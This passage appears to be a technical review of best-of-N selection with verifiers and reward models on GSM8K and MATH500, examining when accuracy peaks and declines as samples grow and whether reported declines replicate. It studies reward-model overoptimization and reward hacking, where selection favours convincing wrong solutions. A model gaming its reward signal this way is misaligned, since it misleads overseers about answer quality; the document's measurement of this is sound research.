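Cobbe and colleagues trained two systems on GSM8K training sets of different sizes and compared a finetuned model that answered once with a generator whose verifier chose among 100 solutions. The verifier didn't help with few training problems but gave a strong boost with enough of them, and the 175B verifier needed fewer problems than the 6B one to overtake finetuning. They estimated that the finetuned 175B model would need at least 100 times more training data to solve 80% of the test problems. A smaller training set probably weakened the generator as well, since it learned from the same problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier.

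In their small-scale experiment, Lightman and colleagues varied the number of labelled solutions per training problem instead of the number of problems. Accuracy at best-of-500 rose as they went from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

These two ways of adding data might affect the peak differently. Adding problems exposes the verifier to more kinds of question, while adding solutions per problem exposes it to rarer mistakes on the same questions. Rare mistakes are more likely to appear among the samples when N is large. Lightman and colleagues left open how many distinct problems a verifier needs.

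Later papers also find that more data helps at a fixed N. *R-PRM* (2025) measures how well a step-level verifier finds errors in ProcessBench, a benchmark of step-by-step solutions. The score rose from 52.6 with 12,800 training samples to 65.2 with 285,000. *AceMath* (2024) finds that the benefit depends on the verifier's size. On GSM8K, verifiers of every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters improved steadily with more data. On harder test sets, the verifiers with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved, but the smallest ones barely did.

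*HSRM* (2026) reports both best-of-8 accuracy and AUC for solutions from Qwen3-1.7B.

| Test set | Training problems | Best-of-8 accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25 | 83.4% | 0.612 |
| GSM8K | 500 | 86.2% | 0.716 |
| MATH500 | 10 | 75.5% | 0.528 |
| MATH500 | 125 | 77.8% | 0.596 |

On GSM8K, the extra training data raised 2·AUC − 1 from 0.22 to 0.43. The accuracy gain from a second sample is proportional to this quantity, so that gain roughly doubled. But AUC can improve a lot without any change among the few highest-scoring solutions, which determine where accuracy starts to fall as more samples are added.

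### Training on convincing wrong solutions

Adding more ordinary training data provides few examples of the mistakes that cause a decline, because those mistakes are rare. Lightman and colleagues tested a way to collect more useful examples. They trained a small step-level verifier on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem and choose training solutions for a second verifier. Four fifths of the chosen solutions were the highest-scoring wrong ones, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those that remained, right or wrong. They then used their large verifier to label the steps.

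Lightman and colleagues estimated that, at best-of-500, labelling selected solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random ones. They based this on the slopes of lines fitted to the two sets of results. The verifier with the most data, 200 selected solutions per problem, fell slightly below its trend line. Lightman and colleagues think this is because 200 is a large part of a pool of 1,000, which leaves the selection with little variety.

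There is good reason to expect this kind of data to move the peak to a larger N. If an overrated mistake again appears in one of every 1,000 solutions, five random solutions have a 0.5% chance of including it, while a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance. If the pool includes it, the selector will probably put it among the five solutions it passes on. The second verifier would then train on over a hundred times as many examples of the mistake for the same number of labels, and these are the solutions that a best-of-1,000 search would select.

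The weakness of this approach is that the second verifier may wrongly accept different solutions than the selector does. Once it has learned to reject the wrong solutions that the selector scores highly, another kind of wrong solution will rank highest, and that kind may not be any rarer. Retraining the selector during data collection should help, but when Lightman and colleagues tried this at small scale, the process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting verifiers were no better.

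*Let's Verify Step by Step* doesn't test whether training on convincing wrong solutions instead of random ones moves the peak. It compares the two only at N = 500, and the small verifiers whose accuracy it plots across N were all trained on random solutions. Its large step-level verifier was trained on convincing wrong solutions, and the paper reports no decline for it, but there was no counterpart trained on random solutions to compare it with.

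*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to a direct test, but it studied general-purpose reward models. It used reinforcement learning to generate answers that fool a reward model, then added them to the model's training data. The new reward models were harder to exploit when other language models trained against them. Training against a reward model is a different kind of optimisation from best-of-N, though, and doesn't give a peak in N.

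### A formula that separates height from position

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by treating a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers to general instructions, such as questions and writing tasks. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons, used them to pick the best of n answers, and checked how the gold model scored their picks.

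As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gain over a single answer with

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and d is the square root of the KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here how far the selected answers are from the generator's usual ones. For best-of-N it depends only on N. It is the average logarithm of the rank density N·u^(N−1) over the selected samples, which is

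KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The slope of R is α − 2βd, so the gain is largest at

d = α/(2β),

where it equals α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

If more training data doubles both α and β, the gain doubles at every N and the peak stays where it was. The peak moves only if the ratio α/β changes. Higher accuracy at N = 100 or N = 500 therefore doesn't show whether the peak moved outward, moved inward or stayed in place.

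The table converts N into d. The last column gives the gain as a share of the gain at the peak, assuming that α/β puts the peak at N = 400, the value from 2021.

| N | KL | d | Share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 78% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 98% |
| 400 | 4.99 | 2.23 | 100% |
| 3,200 | 7.07 | 2.66 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 83% |

The gain hardly changes between 100 and 3,200 samples. If a verifier added 20 points of accuracy at its peak and followed this curve, it would lose 0.7 points by 3,200 samples, or about nine problems on GSM8K. This fits Cobbe and colleagues' remark that 100 samples give most of the benefit. But their verifier may not have followed the formula, which describes a preference score, not accuracy.

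Such a flat peak is also easy to move. Raising α/β by 10% would move the peak from 400 samples to about 1,140, and lowering it by 10% would move it to about 150. Even a small effect of training data on α/β would therefore move the measured peak a lot, as would a small error in measuring the curve.

The formula itself has decent support for preference scores. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran a test up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well.

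### What Gao and colleagues found about data

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" has its cleanest results on reward model size. With the training data held at 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients α and β changed smoothly with the number of parameters. β, which causes the decline, shrank as the reward model grew, and the paper describes the peak as coming later for larger reward models.

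"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports best-of-n results for every combination of reward-model size and data size. More data gave higher gold scores and "less goodharting" (the effect of Goodhart's law), though the fitted coefficients α and β didn't scale as cleanly with data as with model size. The text doesn't state where the peak was for any amount of data, and the plot covering all the combinations shows the maximum gold score, which is the height of the peak. The paper also plots whole curves for different amounts of data with one small reward model, and these decline less with more data. This is some evidence that more data reduces the decline, but it doesn't give a rule for how far the peak moves.

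Gao and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. The larger models did not need much less data to pass this threshold. This differs from the 2021 result, where the 175B verifier began to help with fewer training problems than the 6B one, and Gao and colleagues warn that it also contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

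The threshold depended on the number of distinct comparisons rather than the amount of training. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, but one pass over 8,000 raised it substantially. For a math verifier, this would suggest collecting new solutions rather than training longer on the old ones.

Gao and colleagues also estimated the effect of collecting fresh labels during optimisation, which is close to what Lightman and colleagues did with convincing wrong solutions. Their formula for reinforcement learning has the same shape, with a logarithm in the second term: R(d) = d(α − β ln d). If the optimisation runs in k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each round, the final gain increases by

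βd · ln k.

The extra gain comes entirely from the term that causes the decline. The calculation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up, and testing it was left to later work.

### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied data size and N together on a larger scale. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts, so they could plot best-of-N up to N = 8,192.

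Their theory explains why the amount of data should limit the useful amount of search. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only some fraction p of these are relevant to a given prompt. So the comparisons can't support a larger gain than picking the best of about 2pM answers, whose scores the theory takes to be normally distributed. Combined with the limit from KL divergence, this gives

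gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence should grow like ln(pM). Since KL is close to ln N − 1 for large N, the largest useful N would grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

That simple rule goes further than the theorem. The upper bound on the gain stops rising, which would give a plateau, but it doesn't determine when, or whether, the gain starts to fall. The procedure used to show that the bound is nearly reachable uses ln(p√(2M)) instead, which would let N grow only with the square root of the data. The theory therefore leaves a wide range for the best N, and a real reward model could peak outside it.

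Aouad and colleagues recorded the gain at the best N for each reward model. With the 0.6B models, the gain followed a straight line in √(ln M) very closely (R² = 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), and the difference was not statistically significant. Returns diminish quickly, since √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as M grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

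This result is also about the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues plot selection curves for four data sizes (600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons), but they don't list the N at which each curve peaks or fit a law to those values. They pick the best N from a grid that ends at 8,192, so if a curve were still rising there, its best N would be 8,192.

The training set grew through added prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. This resembles the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, who added problems, more than the one by Lightman and colleagues, who added solutions. Only 14 of the 128 test prompts carried a mathematics tag, and the gold model's score was the measure of success for all of them, so a well-written wrong solution could still have scored well.

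### Verifier size and unfamiliar generators in math

Besides N, math studies have mainly varied the size of the verifier. On MATH500, accuracy peaked within the tested range of N with the 1B verifier trained by Zhang, Wang and colleagues but not with their 3B verifier, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models peak later. If the results in *AceMath* carry over, more data probably would not have prevented this decline in the 1B verifier, because small verifiers gained little from extra data on hard problems.

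Studies have also tested verifiers on generators they weren't trained on. *Does RLHF Scale?* describes best-of-N tests on math with later checkpoints of the generator, because the reward models had been trained only on an early one. The paper reports that best-of-N results fell and suggests that noise was disturbing the reward model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found declines with stronger generators, but none of the verifiers in those tests had been trained on the stronger generators' solutions. The verifiers may have misjudged an unfamiliar style of solution. Alternatively, the stronger generators may have solved more of the problems easily, which leaves more accuracy to lose and less to gain as N grows. Testing a verifier trained on the stronger generator's solutions on the same pools would distinguish between these explanations.

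The preference experiments don't suggest that a stronger generator alone moves the peak to a smaller n. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, which in best-of-n means almost the same n. The larger generator gained less from selection because it started from a higher score. But they compared only two generators, and the gold score, unlike accuracy, has no 100% limit to compress the gains on easy questions.

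## Which declines held up when examined again

Most of the declines described so far were each seen in a single experiment by one group. Another group can check a decline with a *direct replication*, which runs the same verifier on the same problems over the same range of N, with freshly sampled solutions, to test whether the decline was luck. A *looser replication* tries a similar verifier elsewhere, for example with another generator or test set, to test whether such declines are common. None of the studies covered here directly replicates another group's decline, so the evidence comes from looser replications and from arithmetic on the published numbers.

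### How large a drop must be to count

If a share a of n test problems comes out right, the standard error of that score is

√(a(1 − a)/n).

The standard error of an accuracy score is 2.0 percentage points on MATH500 at 70% accuracy and 0.8 points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems at 90% accuracy. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large. Given these standard errors, every fall in the tables of Zhang, Wang and colleagues could be noise.

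That standard is too strict for a selection curve, because every point uses the same problems and most of them come out the same at both values of N. A paired test uses only the problems that flip between right and wrong. If the change in N made no difference, each flipped problem would be equally likely to go either way. The net loss would then vary by about the square root of the number of flips, so a decline should exceed roughly twice that to count as real.

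| Test set | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss | Twice √flips | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 12 | 6 | 6 (1.2 points) | 8.5 | 24% |
| GSM8K | 40 | 20 | 20 (1.5 points) | 15.5 | 1.3% |

In both (invented) rows, accuracy fell by a little over a point, and twice as many problems went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Only the GSM8K result is significant. It had 60 changed problems, which chance alone would rarely split two to one, whereas chance would often split the 18 in the other row that unevenly.

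A small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. In *FAER* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B answered 512 GSM8K training problems once with each of two prompts. Changing the prompt turned 31 answers from right to wrong and 27 from wrong to right, so 58 problems flipped for a net loss of four. If 11% of problems also flip when N changes, a decline on MATH500 would have to reach about 15 problems, or 3 points, to be distinguishable from chance.

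Few papers on selection curves report flips. *CoBa* (2026), on dividing compute between generating and verifying, follows good practice. Its methods choose from the same stored solutions, and a comparison counts as significant only if the 95% confidence interval of the paired difference excludes zero. For papers that print only the accuracies, two pieces of arithmetic help:

- At least as many problems flipped as the net loss. Five flips all go the same way 6% of the time by chance, and six do so 3% of the time. So in a single run, a net loss of fewer than six problems can't pass the usual 5% test. Six problems are 1.2 points on MATH500 and 0.5 on GSM8K.
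- If a share f of the problems flips, a fall of size δ needs about 4f/δ² test problems to stand out. For f = 5% and a fall of one point, that is 2,000 problems, more than either test set has.

Measuring from the peak exaggerates the decline, so a cleaner test would use half of the problems to find the N at which accuracy peaks and the other half to measure the decline from that N.

### One pool of samples for the whole curve

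The formula that Hosseini and colleagues use removes the noise from choosing subsets of a pool, but not the noise from having only one pool per problem. A single solution in that pool can matter a lot. For example, if a pool has four solutions and only the one the verifier scores highest is wrong, every subset that includes that solution gives a wrong answer.

| Subset size k | Subsets | Subsets with the wrong solution | Best-of-k accuracy |
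|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For k = 2, the formula gives the four ranked solutions weights of 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. Only the second and third add to accuracy, for a total of 0.5. In a pool of M solutions with the same flaw, accuracy would be 1 − k/M, so a single solution would make it fall smoothly to zero as k grows. A fresh pool might not contain such a solution.

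The estimate is still correct on average, and many of these chance errors cancel over hundreds of problems. But the errors at neighbouring values of k are closely correlated, so an unlucky pool of samples produces a smooth decline. The smoothness of a curve is therefore not evidence that its decline is real, and error bars from resampling one pool don't measure how much the curve would change with a new pool.

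Reusing a pool is less risky when estimating coverage. Brown and colleagues estimate coverage as 1 − C(M − c, k)/C(M, k), where c is the number of correct solutions in the pool of M. This estimate doesn't depend on the verifier's ranking, so it can't fall as k grows. In the example with four solutions, it is 0.75 at k = 1 and 1 from k = 2 onwards.

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the MATH samples from Brown and colleagues and found another problem with coverage at large N. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers that a program can guess. A list of the 1,000 most common answers in the training set, made without reading the questions, contained the correct answer to 73% of the same 128 test problems. With 1,000 samples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97%, and ten of its samples plus 990 guesses covered 91%. The paper also examined ten solutions with correct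 final answers from Pythia-12B, a weaker model, and found faulty reasoning in nine.

Some of the gap that Brown and colleagues found between high coverage and flat accuracy may therefore come from answers that were correct by luck, which a good verifier should reject. This doesn't affect whether the accuracy curve was flat.

### The steepest reported decline

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported a far steeper fall than those in the earlier tables. They trained three verifiers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math on PRM800K, the human step labels published by Lightman and colleagues. The generator, Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct, has 48 times as many parameters as each verifier. They also trained their proposed "hierarchical" verifier on pairs of consecutive steps, so that it could credit a step that corrects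 a mistake in the previous one. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Verifier | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-level | 62.2 | 67.7 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 63.3 |
| Step-level | 70.0 | 64.4 | 61.1 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
| Hierarchical | 72.2 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

Wang, Jiang and colleagues don't give the number of test problems next to these results. Every score matches a multiple of 1/90, truncated. For example, 63/90 is 0.700 and 52/90 is 0.5777. By this arithmetic, the test set has about 90 problems, so each is worth 1.1 points and the standard error of a single score is about 5 points.

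The step-level verifier solved 11 fewer problems at N = 24 than at N = 2. That drop passes the paired test if no more than about 30 of the 90 problems changed between right and wrong, but the paper doesn't report how many did. Accuracy also fell with every increase in N over that range. Five unrelated values would come out in strictly falling order only once in 120 times, so the decline is probably more than luck. The outcome-level verifier's fall of four problems from its peak at N = 4 is too small to pass the paired test.

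Wang, Jiang and colleagues' search produces one answer per problem, which amounts to a single run whatever the value of N. They argue that their results are statistically robust because the data sets are large (they cite PRM800K's 800,000 annotated steps) and because the search averages over a vast number of candidate solutions. But annotated steps are not test problems, and the search keeps only one candidate at each step. A six-step solution at N = 24 involves 144 candidate steps and still ends in one answer.

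Only the outcome-level row in the table is for ordinary best-of-N. The step-level and hierarchical verifiers choose among N candidates for the next step, so the steepest decline is weak evidence of where best-of-N over whole solutions would peak.

The same paper has a looser replication with the same 72B generator and a step-level verifier trained on automatic labels. To make the labels, a program built a tree of partial solutions with a 7B generator and scored each step by the share of solutions continuing from it that were correct. Accuracy rose from 23.3% at N = 2 to 48.8% at N = 24 and 70.0% at N = 512. It therefore rose over the range where the other verifier's accuracy fell, but this verifier needed 512 candidates to reach the accuracy the other had with two.

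The low start comes mostly from formatting errors, not mathematical ones. In this experiment the prompt required numbered steps and allowed at most six. The 72B model often broke this format, and the grading script then couldn't find its answer. Extra candidates may have helped partly by giving the verifier more correctly formatted steps to choose from. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the second verifier judged reasoning better, but it does show that step-by-step search with this generator doesn't always get worse as N grows.

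Another curve in the paper shows how easily a peak can appear by chance on 90 problems. With a 7B generator, the step-level verifier trained on automatic labels scored 60.0% at N = 8 but 54.4% at N = 16, or five fewer problems solved. If the experiment had stopped there, accuracy would have appeared to peak at N = 8, but it reached 72.2% at N = 512.

Accuracy declined little or not at all on larger test sets. On MATH500, with the 7B generator, the step-level verifier's accuracy rose from 46.8% at N = 2 to 68.8% at N = 512. On GSM8K, it fell from 92.7% at N = 256 to 91.8% at N = 512, a loss of about 12 problems. That drop would be statistically significant only if no more than about 36 problems changed between correct and incorrect. The hierarchical verifier's accuracy on MATH500 was roughly flat, with three fewer problems solved at N = 512 than at N = 64.

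### A decline that appeared again with another generator

The best-supported decline is the one Huang and colleagues found on GSM8K with OASST, the reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested OASST on the same benchmark, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and up to 512 samples. Block also co-wrote the paper by Huang and colleagues, so this check is not fully independent. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N and the accuracy at N = 512 for three ways of choosing a solution.

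| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH500, peak | MATH500, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST score | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| Typicality only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| OASST score and typicality | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the OASST score fell by 7.8 points, or about 103 of the 1,319 problems. This decline would pass the paired test even if every problem had flipped between correct and incorrect, because the threshold would then be a net loss of 73 problems (twice the square root of 1,319). A separate experiment in the paper gave almost the same accuracies, 78.9% and 71.2%. Yu and colleagues also plotted curves for two other small reward models, with 0.6 billion and about 1 billion parameters, and accuracy fell at large N with both.

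The typicality rows suggest why. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce OASST's internal features on ordinary answers from the generator. Its error is large on answers unlike its training answers, so a small error marks a typical answer. Choosing the most typical answer, without scoring quality, did better than choosing by OASST's score. This supports the idea that the wrong solutions chosen at large N are unusual, and that the reward model has no good basis to judge them.

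Subtracting the typicality error from OASST's score removed most of the decline in accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' table, accuracy still falls 1.5 points from its peak, or about 20 problems, although they write that it improved with N throughout.

The MATH500 results need more caution. A peak of 11.5% is suspiciously low, given that the somewhat larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time with a single answer. The prompt in the paper's examples requires a number after a special marker, but many MATH answers are fractions or expressions. If the grader accepts only that format, it would mark some correct solutions wrong. Such strict grading could also account for part of the decline on GSM8K. In one example, the solution that OASST ranked first out of 1,000 had a wrong answer and also did not follow the required format.

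### Nobody has rerun the 2021 experiment

OpenAI published the GSM8K problems but not the 6B generator and verifier whose accuracy peaked at 400 samples, so outside groups can't repeat the experiment exactly. They could train a similar verifier on 100 solutions per problem and test it with up to 3,200 samples, but none of the studies covered here did.

The closest attempt is V-STaR, whose pool of 1,000 solutions per GSM8K problem extends past 400. Its lead over majority voting shrank at large N, but Hosseini and colleagues don't report a fall in the verifier's own accuracy. They also saw no gain from weighting votes by the verifier's scores, whereas Cobbe and colleagues gained from letting the highest-scoring solutions vote. If V-STaR had often selected wrong solutions because its verifier overrated them, voting should have helped there too.

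Other verifiers have since shown a similar rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, but at different values of N. Declines may be easier to see on GSM8K than on other benchmarks. Yona and colleagues left it out of their study because about ten samples already give high coverage, so accuracy has more room to fall than to rise at larger N.

### Open verifiers on a shared pool

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a systematic re-test. It introduced a verifier that writes out its checks and runs Python code, and compared it with 15 existing models at N = 32, 64 and 128. All of them chose from the same fixed pool of solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the existing models at N = 32 and, after the arrow, at N = 128. Gaokao is a set of problems from China's university entrance exam.

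| Verifier | Kind | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Step-level | 66.6 → 66.6 | 90.0 → 89.6 | 43.1 → 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Step-level | 65.2 → 70.2 | 94.5 → 95.4 | 50.9 → 54.3 |
| Skywork-PRM | Step-level | 61.6 → 65.6 | 92.5 → 93.4 | 46.0 → 46.8 |
| EurusPRM, stage 1 | Step-level | 38.8 → 33.8 | 70.0 → 62.5 | 33.2 → 26.8 |
| EurusPRM, stage 2 | Step-level | 36.0 → 31.0 | 66.0 → 57.5 | 29.1 → 25.7 |
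| GRM-Gemma, 2B | General-purpose | 45.6 → 46.6 | 77.9 → 73.4 | 33.5 → 33.2 |
| Starling-RM, 34B | General-purpose | 50.0 → 50.8 | 88.4 → 86.3 | 40.5 → 39.0 |

The *Math-Shepherd* paper of 2023 reported a downward trend for 7B verifiers, apparently on GSM8K. In the 2026 table, the released 7B verifier solves 333 MATH500 problems at every N and has a net loss of about five on GSM8K, too few to count as a decline. On Gaokao, its accuracy falls by 3.8 points. Other scores in the paper are consistent with a set of 385 problems, so the fall is about 15 problems, which would count as a decline if no more than about 56 answers had changed between right and wrong.

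This replication is looser because the original experiments used LLaMA2 generators and went up to 256 samples. It also starts at N = 32, so it would miss an earlier peak. It does show that accuracy on GSM8K did not keep falling between 32 and 128 samples for this generator. The fall on Gaokao suggests the verifier still overrates some wrong solutions to exam problems unlike the ones it trained on.

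Accuracy declines much more clearly with the two EurusPRM verifiers. On GSM8K, it falls by about 99 and 112 problems between N = 32 and N = 128. Both drops exceed 73 problems, so they are significant regardless of how many problems flipped. On MATH500, it falls by 25 problems with each verifier.

But that test may have a problem besides overrated solutions. In a separate experiment by Zhang, Fu and colleagues, verifiers helped the generator correct its first answer. Subtracting the corrected answers from the scores after correction, and adding back the right answers that became wrong, gives a first-answer accuracy of 47.0% on MATH500 and 80.6% on GSM8K. If the generator was the same in both experiments, EurusPRM did worse than a random pick at every N in the table. That can happen when a verifier receives its input in the wrong format, which also contributed to the decline that Gui and colleagues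 found when they left out the question.

The two general-purpose models in the table follow the same pattern as the outcome-level verifier from Lightman and colleagues, which declined only on the easiest problems. GRM-Gemma loses about 59 problems on GSM8K and Starling-RM about 28, while both end slightly above where they started on the harder MATH500. Math-Shepherd's verifier instead declines on the hard Gaokao problems but not on GSM8K. Accuracy has more room to fall on easy problems because it starts higher, but this is therefore only part of the explanation.

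Zhang, Fu and colleagues write that their 4B verifier keeps improving as N grows, particularly on AIME, a hard American competition. Its AIME accuracy rises from 46.7% to 53.3%, but that is a gain of only two problems out of 30. The improvement on MATH500, from 73.8% to 79.0%, is 26 problems and much better evidence. A 0.6B version of the same verifier fell from 63.2% at N = 64 to 62.2% at N = 128, a loss of five problems, which is too small to count as a decline.

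### When human step labels did worse than outcome labels

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a step-level verifier that did worse on average than a single answer, although earlier comparisons gave some reason to think that such verifiers are less prone to decline. With solutions from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a verifier trained only on human step labels averaged 46.0% accuracy over N = 8 to 128, compared with 51.6% for a single answer. The paper gives only averages over this range, but accuracy must have been below 51.6% for at least one of the tested values of N.

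An outcome-level verifier averaged 62.4% on the same generator. With the other five generators, the step-level verifier improved on a single answer by 0.7 to 13.6 points, so the failure depends on which generator the verifier is paired with. A plausible cause is that this generator is a reasoning model, and such models often correct their mistakes later in the solution. The human labels in PRM800K end at the first wrong step, so a verifier trained on them has no labeled examples of corrected mistakes and may give low scores to sound solutions that contain one. Wang, Jiang and colleagues designed their hierarchical verifier to address the same weakness.

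That explanation is untested for this generator. The curve could have peaked at N = 2 or 4 and then fallen, or fallen from the start.

### A verdict on each decline

In this table, "confirmed" means that another experiment with a similar set-up also found a clear decline, and "contradicted" means that a looser replication found none.

| Reported decline | Size | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
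| Cobbe and colleagues, outcome-level, GSM8K, after N = 400 | Not stated | Other verifiers decline on GSM8K, at other N | Never re-tested |
| Lightman and colleagues, outcome-level, easiest fifth of MATH500 | "Slight" | Two general-purpose models fall on GSM8K but not on MATH500 | Never re-tested |
| Math-Shepherd 7B, step-level, apparently GSM8K | Not stated | Flat from N = 32 to 128 on GSM8K and MATH500, falls on Gaokao | Contradicted for that range |
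| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 1B step-level, MATH500 | 0.7 points over five seeds | None | Never re-tested |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 8B step-level with a stronger generator, MATH500 | 0.9 and 1.0 points over five seeds | None | Never re-tested |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, outcome-level with DeepSeek-RL | 9 problems on MATH500, 13 on GSM8K | None | Never re-tested |
| Huang and colleagues, OASST, GSM8K | Below a single answer at N = 8,192 | Falls 7.8 points by N = 512 with another generator | Confirmed, with a shared author |
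| Gui and colleagues, Tulu-3 8B without the question, MATH500 | 6 points | No clear decline with a placeholder question | Real, but caused partly by the input format |
| Wang, Jiang and colleagues, step-level, 72B generator | About 11 of 90 problems | Rises with other training data, and on MATH500 with a 7B generator | Contradicted by looser tests |
| Zhang, Fu and colleagues, EurusPRM, GSM8K | About 99 and 112 problems | None | Never re-tested |

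The outcome-level declines with DeepSeek-RL may be real, but they are too small to be sure. The net loss of nine problems on MATH500 would be statistically significant if no more than about 20 problems had changed between right and wrong in either direction. For the net loss of 13 on GSM8K, the limit is about 42. Zhang, Wang and colleagues could settle this by counting the changes in their stored results.

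### Rules of thumb for choosing N

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for results like these, that accuracy plateaus or decreases beyond about 64 to 256 samples. Because the rule allows for either a plateau or a decrease, only a curve that keeps rising past 256 samples would contradict it.

Several curves fall outside the range. The 2021 verifier improved up to 400 samples, and the step-level verifier that Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested on MATH500 did best at 512, although that search chose next steps. Lightman and colleagues' step-level verifier was still extending its lead over the outcome-level one as samples approached 1,860. Other curves stopped rising well before 64 samples, including V-STaR's at about 16 and the GSM8K peaks that Gui and colleagues found between 12 and 24. The plateau at around 100 samples with Llama-3 and ArmoRM fits well.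 The range is a reasonable description of one common case, but it doesn't predict what a new verifier will do.

There is a theoretical reason not to expect a universal number. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that plain best-of-N can be optimal, as measured by how often the selected answer beats a rival's, but only if N is tuned. The paper warns that even tuned best-of-N remains open to reward hacking, and proposes sampling from the answers that score above a threshold instead of always taking the top one.

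In ordinary best-of-N, raising N both produces more solutions and makes the winning score more extreme. The threshold separates these two effects. Suppose it admits the top 1% of solutions. With 100 samples, about one solution passes, and the method behaves much like best-of-100. With 10,000 samples, about 100 pass, and the program picks one of them at random, so a rare wrong solution with the highest score wins about one time in 100 instead of every time. More samples locate the threshold more precisely without selecting for more extreme scores.

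Choosing the threshold still requires the same labelled problems as choosing N, and the measurement is hard in either case. If 5% of the answers change between right and wrong when N goes from 100 to 400, detecting a half-point difference in accuracy takes about 8,000 problems, around six times the size of GSM8K's test set. Where the curve is flat, the setting that uses less compute is usually the sensible choice, since the experiment can't detect a benefit from the extra compute.
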